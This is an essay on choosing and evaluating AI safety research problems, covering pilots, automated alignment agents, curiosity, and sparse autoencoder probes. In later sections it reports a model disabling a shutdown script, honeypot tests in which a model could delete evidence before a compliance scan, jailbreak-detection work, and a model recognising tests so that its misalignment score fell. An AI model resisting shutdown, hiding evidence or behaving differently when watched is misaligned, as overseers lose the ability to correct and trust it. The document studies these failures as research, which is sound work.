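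The next check is a pilot, a short version of the project meant to produce information rather than a finished result. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Jacob Steinhardt (2018) considers a project that involves building a large dataset and training a model on it. Preparing the dataset could take weeks, so he suggests first downloading a few thousand examples and looking through them by hand to see whether the data is suitable. He also recommends finding a baseline and a ceiling. A baseline is what the simplest method achieves, and it is often hard to beat. Anyone building an interpretability tool to find hidden goals should first see how far a plain search of the training documents gets. To find a ceiling, the researcher gives one component an unfair advantage, such as the correct answers, and measures how well the whole system performs. If it still performs badly, there is no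 point in building the real component.

How much a pilot helps depends on its accuracy. Suppose each project takes four months and 30% of ideas would work. A researcher who carries out every idea gets 0.075 successes a month. Now add a two-week pilot that gives promising results for 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. The researcher goes ahead with 38% of the ideas, of which 63% work, and spends an average of about two months per idea, including the pilot. The success rate rises to 0.119 a month, nearly 60% higher. But if the pilot gives promising results for only 40% of the good ideas and still 20% of the bad ones, the rate is 0.078, only slightly better than with no pilot.

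Missing a good idea is therefore a serious loss, and a small pilot can easily miss one. A pilot with a third of the training data would probably have missed emergent misalignment, for instance. Steinhardt warns that researchers tend to conclude from a failed experiment that they have ruled out an approach, when they have ruled out only one of perhaps a thousand possible versions of it. He tries to work out why the attempt failed, because the reason may apply to the whole approach or be easy to get around.

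There is some evidence from outside AI that exploring is worthwhile. *Exploit or Explore?* studied how structural-biology laboratories divided their experiments among an enormous number of projects, each an attempt to find the shape of one molecule. In simulations where the laboratories didn't explore, they produced substantially less work and received far fewer citations. However, those laboratories could quickly see whether they had found a shape, while pilots in AI safety rarely give such clear results.

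### Which part to do first

Many projects have several parts that all have to succeed. Steinhardt used to start with the easiest, then find a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to throw away the plan and most of his work. He says he made little progress for over a year, then finished a project about every four months after changing his approach, though he had changed other things too.

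Suppose a project succeeds only if both of its parts work. Part A takes one month and has a 90% chance of success, and part B takes two months and has a 30% chance. The researcher learns whether a part has worked only at the end of it, and stops if it hasn't. Starting with A takes 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 months on average, because the researcher attempts B only if A works. Starting with B takes 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.3 months. The project has a 27% chance of success in either order, so over many such projects each success takes about 8.5 months of work with B first and 10.4 with A first.

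To see the general rule, let part $i$ take time $t_i$ and succeed with probability $p_i$, and likewise for part $j$. Doing $i$ first is quicker on average when

$$t_i + p_i t_j < t_j + p_j t_i$$

Collecting the terms in $t_i$ on one side and those in $t_j$ on the other, and dividing by $t_i t_j$, gives

$$\frac{1-p_i}{t_i} > \frac{1-p_j}{t_j}$$

Each side is a part's probability of failure per unit of time, and the part with the higher figure should come first. For A this is 0.10 a month and for B it is 0.35. The rule holds for any number of parts. If two neighbouring parts swap places, nothing changes for the parts before them, and the parts after them are just as likely to be reached. Any pair in the wrong order can thus be swapped to save time, until the parts run from the highest figure to the lowest. (Steinhardt thought that with this method one would have to compare every possible order,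 but sorting is enough.)

Steinhardt prefers a version in which failure can become apparent at any moment instead of only at the end. If it is equally likely to appear in every remaining hour, the figure to sort by is $-\ln(p)/t$, which is 0.11 a month for A and 0.60 for B. The two versions usually give the same order, but they differ for an easy task that takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time and a hard one that takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. The first version puts the easy task first, and the second narrowly prefers the hard one. When the figures are that close, the order hardly matters. Rough estimates are also often enough to get the order right. B, for example, should come before A as long as B's chance of success is below 80%.

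This rule can put an easier part before a harder one, so it differs from "do the hardest part first", which people sometimes shorten it to. A ten-month part with a 50% chance of failure has a figure of 0.05 a month, so it should come after a one-month part with a 10% chance of failure, which has a figure of 0.1. The one-month part is much easier, but doing it first could show early on that the project will fail.

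The rule fails when some parts of the problem are not necessary, which was the point debated under the forum post *Focus on the Hardest Part First*. The post argues that solving parts A and B is wasted effort if nobody can solve part C, and that researchers avoid C because A keeps giving them a sense of progress. One commenter replied that researchers should first ask whether C is solvable even in principle, and whether they could get most of the value without it. Good solutions to A and B might make up for a partial solution to C, or combine with something nobody has thought of yet. The post's defence was that alignment does require every part, since a system that is 90% aligned would still kill everyone. The commenter thought this depended on whether a single self-improving AI would take control of everything. People disagree about partial safety measures for much the same reason.

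The parts can also depend on each other. If work on A would teach the researcher how to do B, or produce tools that make B faster, A may belong first despite its lower figure. Sometimes B can't begin without A, as with the dataset and the model, and then the best option is usually a rough version of A just good enough to test B. And after a failure, people often change the plan instead of abandoning it, so the finished parts may not be wasted.

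### When AI agents run the experiments

A two-week pilot is much shorter than a four-month project, but few people would run ten of them before choosing a problem. AI agents can greatly reduce the time this takes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), in small models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and receive a score on several public benchmarks.

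For comparison, 28 safety researchers who had each published on at least one of the problems spent up to eight hours developing a method. They proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, excluding GPU time. The researchers received $150 an hour.

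Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the humans had no chance to test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is. But the improvements don't seem to be just luck. On all ten problems, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

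For a problem with good benchmarks, a researcher can partly measure tractability instead of guessing. A full 48-hour agent run costs around $1,000 plus GPU time. In the earlier example, where the pilot recognises 80% of good ideas, shortening it from two weeks to about a day and a half raises the rate to roughly twice the rate with no pilot. Cheap tests also affect neglectedness, because anyone else can run the same agents on the same benchmarks, so an additional human researcher adds less.

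The number of attempts can overstate how thorough a search was. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power-seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two responses. These methods worked, but if they hadn't, 150 failures would have been strong evidence against one approach and only weak evidence that the problem can't be solved.

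Agents do considerably worse when there is no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model usage. The agents did all the engineering without help, including work that most of the surveyed collaborators had expected to end in unfixable errors. Members of the original teams reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

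The agents' pilot experiments were a large part of the problem. Their first hypotheses resembled the human researchers' early ideas, but they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificially generated datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it was looking for would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The hypotheses were alternatives, so only one of them had to work, but the agents started with the most ambitious and rejected each on a weak test, which left them with their weakest approach.

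A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made many of the same mistakes on one of the questions. But this evidence comes from only two papers. The reviewers had spent months on their own answers and knew that an AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A better setup might also help, since the agents left more than half of their usage budget unused. Even so, a researcher who uses agents for pilots today should probably decide personally how large a test would be fair to the idea, and check the experiment when an agent concludes that something doesn't work.

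### Which problems to leave to AI systems

If AI agents are good at some problems and poor at others, researchers can choose problems partly by considering which ones agents will get to anyway. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, where they can't. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Among these they include steering a body of research, which involves deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing.

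When research results take months to judge, AI agents' mistakes will probably be harder to catch than people's, because training on human approval removes only the errors that humans notice. Agents built from the same model also tend to share blind spots, so ten of them giving up on an idea may be little more evidence against it than one giving up. Once everyone has dropped a direction, nobody finds out what it would have produced.

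Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about empirical alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he argues that much of it looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science has corrected many of its errors, such as the nineteenth-century belief in an ether that carried light, but they point out that it did so by trying things and failing. If researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe, releasing it could cause a catastrophe before anyone can correct the mistake. These positions are compatible for much everyday work, because people can check whether an agent's training method lowered a score but will find it far harder to check whether the lower score means that a future system is safe.

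*Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* proposes five questions for deciding where to direct AI labour:

- Can people tell good work on the problem from work that only looks good?
- Can many agents work on it at once, or does everything wait for one central step?
- Does it break down into short tasks, which agents will be able to do sooner?
- How quickly does progress on it help to align superhuman systems?
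- Can AI companies see why it matters, given that they will probably control most of the AI labour?

The second, third and fifth questions are about how much work agents will do on a problem, while the first and fourth are about whether that work is worth having. Agents could do a lot of work on a problem without producing much of value. The post cites the rush into interpretability as a warning. Agents could repeat that rush faster and at a much larger scale, in an automated form of streetlighting, which means working where progress is easy to see. Agent foundations is nearly the opposite case, because much of it depends on solving a central conceptual problem that nobody knows how to divide up.

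Chen and colleagues suggest that humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and humans refine what the agents find. They say this would not work for failures so new or rare that no benchmark exists, because agents would have nothing to optimise, or for failures that appear only after a model has worked on something for days, because agents can't try hundreds of ideas on them. A person who turns one of those failures into a reliable test makes it much more tractable for everyone else. Nobody could have set agents to work on emergent misalignment in September 2024, because nobody knew it existed. By 2026, one of the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study was running variations on it. The agent found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make the model misbehave more broadly, which was one of the few results the study's reviewers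 found interesting.

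## Interest: curiosity as a guide to problems

Those reviewers found the result interesting in the sense that other researchers would want to know about it. People also call a problem interesting when they can't stop thinking about it. The two kinds of interest often coincide, but a problem can have one without the other, and it can have both without being important.

In 2024, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and former physicist, gave two examples from physics. As a graduate student, he wrote a careful derivation and an open-source program for calculating how light bounces around a stack of thin films. The physics was probably more than a century old, but all the explanations he could find had typos and all the programs had bugs. He treated the work as a hobby and left it out of his dissertation because it contained nothing new. He thinks it probably did far more for solar-cell research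 than his official projects on solar cells. The second example involved one of his advisers, whose group studied multiferroics, a fashionable family of materials with both magnetic and electrical order. The adviser put some under a lamp and found that they generated electricity. Many materials do this, and the effect was neither strong nor promising for practical use, but two papers that Byrnes co-authored on the idea have about 600 and 1,700 citations.

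A problem can interest both the researcher and the field and still matter little for safety. Someone might enjoy spending a year working out how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, tracks who did what in a sentence, and other researchers might enjoy reading the paper. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that such models differ so much from today's systems that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise.

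### Ngo's case for curiosity

Richard Ngo begins his argument against partial safety measures by defending curiosity. He claims that for the most important breakthroughs, it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had even invented the theory. If he is right, a researcher who insists on a theory of change will turn down the work that leads to such breakthroughs. Ngo also thinks that this kind of planning changes how people work, because someone who considers only plans that might succeed within ten years feels scarcity and tension. He says that open-ended curiosity and a wish to uncover deep truths often drive major discoveries. The argument also assumes that AI safety requires discoveries of this kind, and people who expect partial measures to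 be enough can reject that assumption.

The historical premise, which Ngo calls provocative, relies on examples of people whose curiosity led to breakthroughs. Newton also spent years on alchemy and on dating events in the Bible, and few people now remember what he concluded. To know whether curiosity is a good guide, we would need to count the projects that led nowhere. Suppose nine out of ten great breakthroughs came from projects with no theory of change. Ngo's examples would fit equally well whether such projects made up 95% of all projects or only half. In the first case, projects with a theory of change produced breakthroughs about twice as often as those without one. In the second, projects without one produced them nine times as often.

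A strict rule requiring a theory of change would have excluded some great work. That is a good reason for a field not to demand one from everyone, but it gives an individual researcher little idea of their chances of success.

Another commenter agreed that curiosity often drives discoveries, but found this worrying because curiosity had arguably driven progress in AI, and so helped create the danger, until commercial incentives took over in the last few years. The commenter had mostly followed curiosity too, but suspected that this had worked out through luck or some skill they didn't understand. They would hesitate to recommend it even to people already in AI safety, whose work can do harm if they overlook problems that are hard to see.

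Ngo replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition. He said the field set that aim aside when it turned to deep learning, and especially to making models larger, because this improved results that were easier to measure. He admitted that it is easy to fit history to a theory afterwards, and proposed checking whether many researchers avoided deep learning because it explained so little about cognition. He suspected they had, but had not looked it up. Even if he is right, this would show only that some curious people disliked deep learning, and others may have built it out of curiosity.

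The two also disagreed about how much checking curiosity needs. The commenter thought the world now changes too fast for intuition to find good strategies on the first try, so people have to reason explicitly about consequences. But the commenter had also said that humans are very bad at it, which Ngo took as a reason to rely on it less. His point seems stronger against elaborate plans than against simple checks, such as asking whether a result would make AI more capable.

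### Galileo's question and Hamming's condition

David Bau, who runs an interpretability research group, made a similar case in a talk at a December 2025 workshop. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) describes how Galileo heard about the Dutch spyglass in 1609, built his own and improved its magnification from threefold to twentyfold. When he showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, they doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, which had no obvious practical use, and found moons around Jupiter.

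A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity was not idle, since he had long been wrestling with the deepest scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed that some questions are more important than others, and added a passage on Copernicus's claim that the Earth orbits the Sun, which Galileo already found compelling. With that correction, Galileo's case supports a narrower claim than Ngo's, because Galileo knew which large question he hoped to answer even though he could not have said what use Jupiter's moons would be.

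The story also supports seeking understanding for its own sake. Ngo wants curiosity to help make AI safe, while Bau thinks questions such as what it means to think deserve an answer even if there is no practical reason to ask them. AI gives people a second example of intelligence, one they can take apart. Someone who shares Bau's goal has a good reason to follow curiosity, whether or not the work makes AI safer.

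Another reader of the talk suggested that Galileo was curious about Jupiter because he could finally hope for a definite answer. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, set a similar condition for calling a problem important in his 1986 talk "You and Your Research". According to Newport's summary of the talk, also titled *You and Your Research*, Hamming considered a problem important only if its impact is clear and the researcher has a "reasonable attack" on it. Hamming gave the example of time travel, which would have enormous consequences but was not an important problem because nobody had any idea how to begin.

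Hamming's definition combines importance and tractability, which the framework from charity evaluation separates. The advantage is that nobody can call a project important just because its topic is. Under this definition, a problem can also become important as soon as someone invents the right tool, as the study of Jupiter did in 1609. Newport reports Hamming's estimate that most great scientists keep 10 to 20 great problems in mind at once, which makes it easier to notice when a new idea gives them a way to attack one.

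Newton could have passed Hamming's test without being able to give a theory of change. He had good reason to think that explaining how the planets move would matter to science, but he could not have foreseen artificial satellites.

### What other researchers find interesting

Hamming used to ask colleagues what the important problems in their field were. Byrnes proposes also asking researchers which problems would most impress the people they look up to. If the two lists are nearly the same, he thinks they should suspect that they have confused importance with prestige. Some overlap is natural, since people admire important work. But a problem that appears only on the list of important problems is worth a closer look, because it is probably also neglected.

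His suspicion comes from the standards academics use to judge work. They want a result to be new and surprising, to fit a fashionable topic, and to show obvious effort, and Byrnes thinks that people who have absorbed these standards no longer notice them. He quotes a 2018 interview in which Holden Karnofsky describes David Roodman's review of the evidence on whether imprisoning fewer people in the United States would increase crime. Roodman tried to reproduce the best studies, found fatal flaws in about half of them, and concluded that a modest cut in imprisonment would probably not affect crime. This finding would be useful to policymakers, but several journals rejected the paper. Karnofsky says this happened because academics value new insights much more than checking old ones.

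Effort can mislead reviewers in a similar way. In a 2018 blog post, the alignment researcher Abram Demski took a couple of sentences to explain an idea about AI systems that tamper with their own reward. A few months later, a DeepMind group published a 36-page paper that Byrnes says made basically the same point. Byrnes agrees that the extra pages added something, but he thinks most readers would have found the original sentences at least as helpful, though no journal would have published them.

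Byrnes chose these anecdotes to support a complaint, and he calls the whole piece a rant. He also had to correct one of them, in which he suggested that academic conventions had stretched a paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues from a short blog post to 22 pages. Shah replied that a blog post would not have been much shorter than the main paper. AI safety researchers can also publish on forums, where a short clarification can reach readers without peer review. But forum readers have their own tastes, so a researcher who writes for them may still choose problems to impress an audience.

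In their Pragmatic AI Safety series, Hendrycks and Woodside observe that the interest or "coolness" of a problem is a leading motivation for researchers. Anyone who wants more people to work on an important problem therefore has to find parts of it that are well defined and interesting, and fund work on them. This is good advice for someone building a field, because it draws researchers to problems chosen for their importance. For a researcher choosing a project, the same observation is a reason for caution, since whatever makes a problem attractive to one person probably attracts others.

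In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind team expects curiosity-driven basic science to get more attention than its value justifies because so many researchers enjoy it. The team accepts that the most important insights might come from undirected exploration and thinks some fraction of the field should pursue it, though its members disagree about how large that fraction should be. Much of the team's dispute with Ngo is therefore about how many people already follow their curiosity, and neither side offers a count.

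### Limits on exploratory projects

The DeepMind team allows what it calls exploratory projects, in which researchers let curiosity guide their decisions. It asks them to start in a setting that resembles future systems in important ways and looks useful from several points of view, so that whatever they find has a fair chance of mattering. Examples include models that reason at length before they answer and real cases of deception by deployed models. Tiny models and models deliberately trained to misbehave don't qualify, so a project on either needs a more convincing justification in advance.

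One commenter objected that specially trained models can be more informative than ordinary ones. A simple trick may get current models to reveal their secrets, but future models will recognise the trick, and researchers can already train a model to do so. After some discussion, the commenter agreed that free exploration works better in realistic settings, and someone replying on the post's behalf agreed that specially trained models are useful for testing a specific prediction.

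Within the chosen setting, researchers follow their curiosity for a period set in advance. The team aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive, and allows more time when experiments are slow or expensive. Every few days the researchers stop to ask what the main idea is and whether they are in a rabbit hole. At the end they look for an objective test of what they found, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. If they have no test but want to continue, they may extend the period once, again by a fixed amount.

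Researchers who follow their curiosity can design a test after they notice something interesting. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin began with a general interest in what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared a reasoning model's word-by-word predictions with those of its base model and noticed that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. When the base model continued from "Wait", it backtracked fairly well. This suggested that the base model already had the skill but didn't reliably use it at the right time. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

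*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post from 2026, objects that judging work by its results on tasks favors work that scores well over work that produced understanding. This is a serious worry if an exploratory project has to beat the best existing method. But the DeepMind team asks for such comparisons mainly when a project's contribution is a new method. When the contribution is understanding, a surprising prediction that comes true is enough, provided the understanding matters for safety. Venhoff and Arcuschin, for example, did not have to show that their way of comparing models was better than anyone else's.

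Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works with looser limits. Its project on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits into a theory of change, but it began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Another project, led by Christina Lu, started from the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers tried things for a month or two before they found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to this character. That gave them their first testable questions, such as whether strengthening the direction makes the model harder to trick into breaking its rules. A limit of two weeks with one two-week extension might well have ended that project too early.

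Lindsey finds objective tests useful at the end of a project but not much help along the way. The DeepMind team thinks his group can work without them until then because it has excellent judgement about which leads to follow and is among the first to see inside new models, where there is a lot left to find. Most researchers have neither advantage. But when the DeepMind team explored freely in a large set of transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training, which were full of odd behaviour, the work was much less productive until the researchers had a goal in mind.

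Two weeks without a finding is stronger evidence against some kinds of project than others. Suppose 20% of exploratory projects would eventually lead somewhere, and the rest never show any promise. If good projects show promise within two weeks 70% of the time, then two weeks without any lowers the chance that a project is good from 20% to 7%, and the researcher should probably stop. If good projects show promise that early only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 17%. The kind of fundamental work Ngo wants probably resembles the second case, so a two-week limit would end most of it on very little evidence.

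The DeepMind team says that the limit should be longer where feedback is slower, and that researchers can treat it as a point to decide deliberately whether to continue. The team also says they can keep the problem and change only the approach. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the post, Nanda explains that researchers need a limit to help them fail fast, because most of the things they could do are not fruitful.

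The team often recommends that people early in their careers mix the two approaches. These researchers start with a tentative test, work towards it for a few days, and then change it if they have found a better one. Someone who goes through several rounds of free exploration without confirming anything interesting should consider a more focused project, partly because the skills they learn from it will help them explore later.

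## Proxy measures: judging progress before the outcome is known

The tentative tests that the DeepMind team recommends to newcomers are examples of proxy tasks. A proxy task is an objective task that gives early evidence of progress towards a goal nobody can measure yet, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls a North Star. For example, the goal might be to stop future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. Nobody can experiment on future models, but a researcher can try to remove this behavior from a current model that shows it.

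The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would make them believe they had moved towards the real goal. If it wouldn't, they need a different task. Raising a score from 80% to 90% doesn't show progress towards that goal if they can't name anything new they believe about future models as a result.

Testing a prediction can serve as a proxy task, just as a benchmark can. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about whether the maths or the shutdown came first. If so, a clearer prompt should fix the problem. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time.

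The team came to insist on such tests after spending much of 2024 without them.

### The hope behind sparse autoencoders

A network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, many of them from units called neurons. The list is hard to read because most neurons don't stand for a single concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspect that networks represent each concept as a combination of neurons because they have to represent more concepts than they have neurons.

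A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find those combinations. It rewrites the activity $x$ as

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the combination of neurons that makes up feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. There are usually more features than neurons, but only a few should be active at once. Researchers therefore train the SAE to minimise

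$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is how far the rewritten activity is from the original. The second penalizes active features, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra error the researchers will accept to get a sparser description, one with fewer active features.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion samples of its activity. The smallest SAE had 512 features and the largest had 131,072. Many features had a fairly clear meaning. For example, one was active on long strings of A, C, G and T, the letters used to write DNA sequences. If the method also worked on large models, researchers could watch for a particular feature, or turn it up or down to change the model's behaviour predictably. This possibility excited people who worried about deceptive models.

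In the same paper, Bricken and colleagues warned that they had spent a long time looking for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, and had found nothing satisfactory. They relied instead on a combination of signs: whether features made sense to a person, how often features were active, the reconstruction error, and results on artificial networks where they already knew the right answer.

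### Better reconstructions

In an April 2024 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. It judged progress mostly by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. Letting more features be active reduces the error, so a fair comparison keeps the number of active features fixed. If an old design leaves 10% of the variation in the model's activations unexplained with 50 active features, and a new design leaves 8% unexplained with the same number, the new one is better.

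A related measure is how much of the model's ability remains when researchers replace its internal activity with the SAE's reconstruction. If a model's average prediction loss (lower is better) is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the reconstruction, and 10 with the activity deleted, the SAE recovers 7.8 of the 8.0 points that deletion adds, or 97.5%.

Both measures could show that one SAE was better than another, but not whether either was good enough for anything. When the figure is 97.5%, an average over ordinary text can't show whether the missing 2.5% is unimportant detail or includes exactly the concept that a safety researcher needs. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but nobody expected one. The DeepMind team later asked what a lower but still non-zero error means, and how small would be small enough, but had no answer.

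Reconstruction error was therefore a poor proxy by the team's own criterion. The researchers did clear some basic hurdles, such as showing that SAEs still worked on very large models. But they say that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* they learned little about whether SAEs could make any activity readable, the question that had motivated the work.

### Testing SAEs on a practical task

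In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same team reported a different kind of test. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, SAEs should already let people do something useful that would be hard without them. The team chose the task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the request includes a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safeguards).

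The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of all the model's activations. The team expected it to do well on requests like those in its training data. But a probe limited to a few meaningful SAE features should do better on unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) requests, because it would have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns.

The team used Google's Gemma 2 9B model, with 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and included new jailbreaks, as well as harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a nasty prompt in capital letters. The team measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of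 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

The linear probe scored 1.0 in training, 1.0 in validation and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to outperform the linear probe. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

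Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activity, to test whether the reconstruction had lost information useful for probing. The table shows the resulting drop in score.

| SAE | Drop on familiar test requests | Drop on unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the probe puts roughly 50 in every 1,000 pairs of unfamiliar requests in the wrong order, compared with about one when it reads the activity directly. The loss is tiny on familiar requests. The lost information mattered mainly in the unusual cases that a safety monitor is meant to catch, and the standard measures did not show this.

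Another practical test was unlearning, or removing particular knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. Other researchers got poor results when they used SAEs for this, even though SAEs seemed well suited to finding the features that carried the knowledge and switching them off. A separate group got poor results using SAEs to steer a model's behaviour. Smith and colleagues found their own result disheartening but said they would not have changed direction because of it alone. They changed direction because several independent projects had failed in different ways.

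*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by Subhash and Josh, describes the broadest of these projects. They collected 113 classification datasets, some of them hard, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They measured how much the final score improved when a researcher choosing the best of five standard methods could also choose SAE probes. SAE probes gave no advantage, whether the researcher had very little data, unbalanced data, wrong labels or test data from a different source. Newer SAE designs had better reconstruction but did not do significantly better than older ones on these tasks, which is the most direct evidence that the field had been improving the wrong measure.

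The DeepMind team then gave SAE research a lower priority, but kept SAEs for finding things nobody had thought to look for. Researchers had used them, for example, to discover that a model internally distinguishes people and places it knows facts about from those it doesn't, and to help find a goal that others had deliberately hidden in a model. Smith and colleagues also used SAEs to check their own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests was a feature for question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this difference, which probably improved the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs.

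Subhash and Josh had similar success finding faults in datasets, but they got the same results with ordinary probes. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mainly made the faults easier to notice, which is a real benefit but a much smaller one than people had hoped for in 2023.

### A mistake, or a bet that ended late?

The DeepMind team says it made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster if it had used proxy tasks from the start. This criticizes how the team measured its work and doesn't imply that it should never have started. A good decision can turn out badly, so the choice should be judged by what researchers knew in late 2023. They had a new tool with striking early results and a plausible route to something very valuable, so working on it for six months seems like a reasonable bet.

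The long wait for a practical test is harder to defend. Bricken and colleagues had said that they lacked a good measure, and a linear probe is one of the quickest methods in the field to run. Someone could presumably have run a rough version of the harmful-intent test in the first half of 2024. SAEs were less developed then, so researchers could reasonably have blamed a failure on the particular SAE. An early test would therefore have been weaker evidence than the one in 2025, but it would have given researchers something more useful to work on than reducing error further.

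No single test could have settled whether SAEs were a major advance. Suppose a researcher gives them a 20% chance of becoming one, and expects a major advance to fail half of such practical tests and a more ordinary tool to fail 90% of them. After one failure, the chance falls to 12%. After four independent failures it falls to about 2%, or to 7% if the failures have related causes and count as only two. These numbers are invented, but they show how a team could reasonably continue after its own test failed and then stop on learning that other teams' tests had failed too.

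The tests may also have been unfair. A commenter on Subhash and Josh's post argued that even an SAE that found every feature perfectly might lose to ordinary probes. Some tasks depend on a combination of many features, which a probe limited to a few features can't represent. The model may also have no simple feature for the concept at the layer the researchers chose. Another commenter pointed out that in the harmful-intent test, an SAE might correctly find the model's own concept, which is close to harmful intent but not identical to the concept in the labels. Someone who wants to understand the model should care about the model's concept.

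This is a good objection, and Smith and colleagues largely accept it. They write that in hindsight they are much less sure that even the best possible SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. The reply under Subhash and Josh's post was that SAEs would still be much less useful in practice if they captured the model's concepts rather than the ones people need. So the results are strong evidence against using SAEs as detectors but fairly weak evidence against using them for discovery. The DeepMind team's criterion covers only what success would show, and the SAE case suggests that researchers should also consider, before running the test, what failure would show.

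Others think it is too early to judge interpretability as a whole. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that people once dismissed neural networks as a dead end. He admits that he has no success story for safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, with no known help from interpretability. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would rely on behavioural tests in the near term. But he would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects those tests to fail eventually.

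Within about two months, a prominent set of behavioural tests did fail, and interpretability helped to show how. Similar evidence followed in 2026, when Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the report published with a new model) reported that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Researchers can make such claims without a complete account of the network, which supports the decision to settle for partial understanding. These claims don't show whether a few more years of work on SAEs would have produced a complete account.

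### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the score of zero

One proxy measure failed with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose misalignment score fell to zero partly because the model recognised the tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the main test as 100 artificial scenarios, called honeypots, that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, the model works for a company and has been sharing its trade secrets with students. It learns that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the evidence unseen during a maintenance window. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any scenario, but in more than 80% of them it remarked that it seemed to be in a test.

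Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the model's internal activity that might represent this recognition. They took ten from SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They got another four by taking the difference in activity between two short texts, such as one stating that a scenario is fictional and one stating that it is real. They then suppressed one direction at a time and reran the tests.

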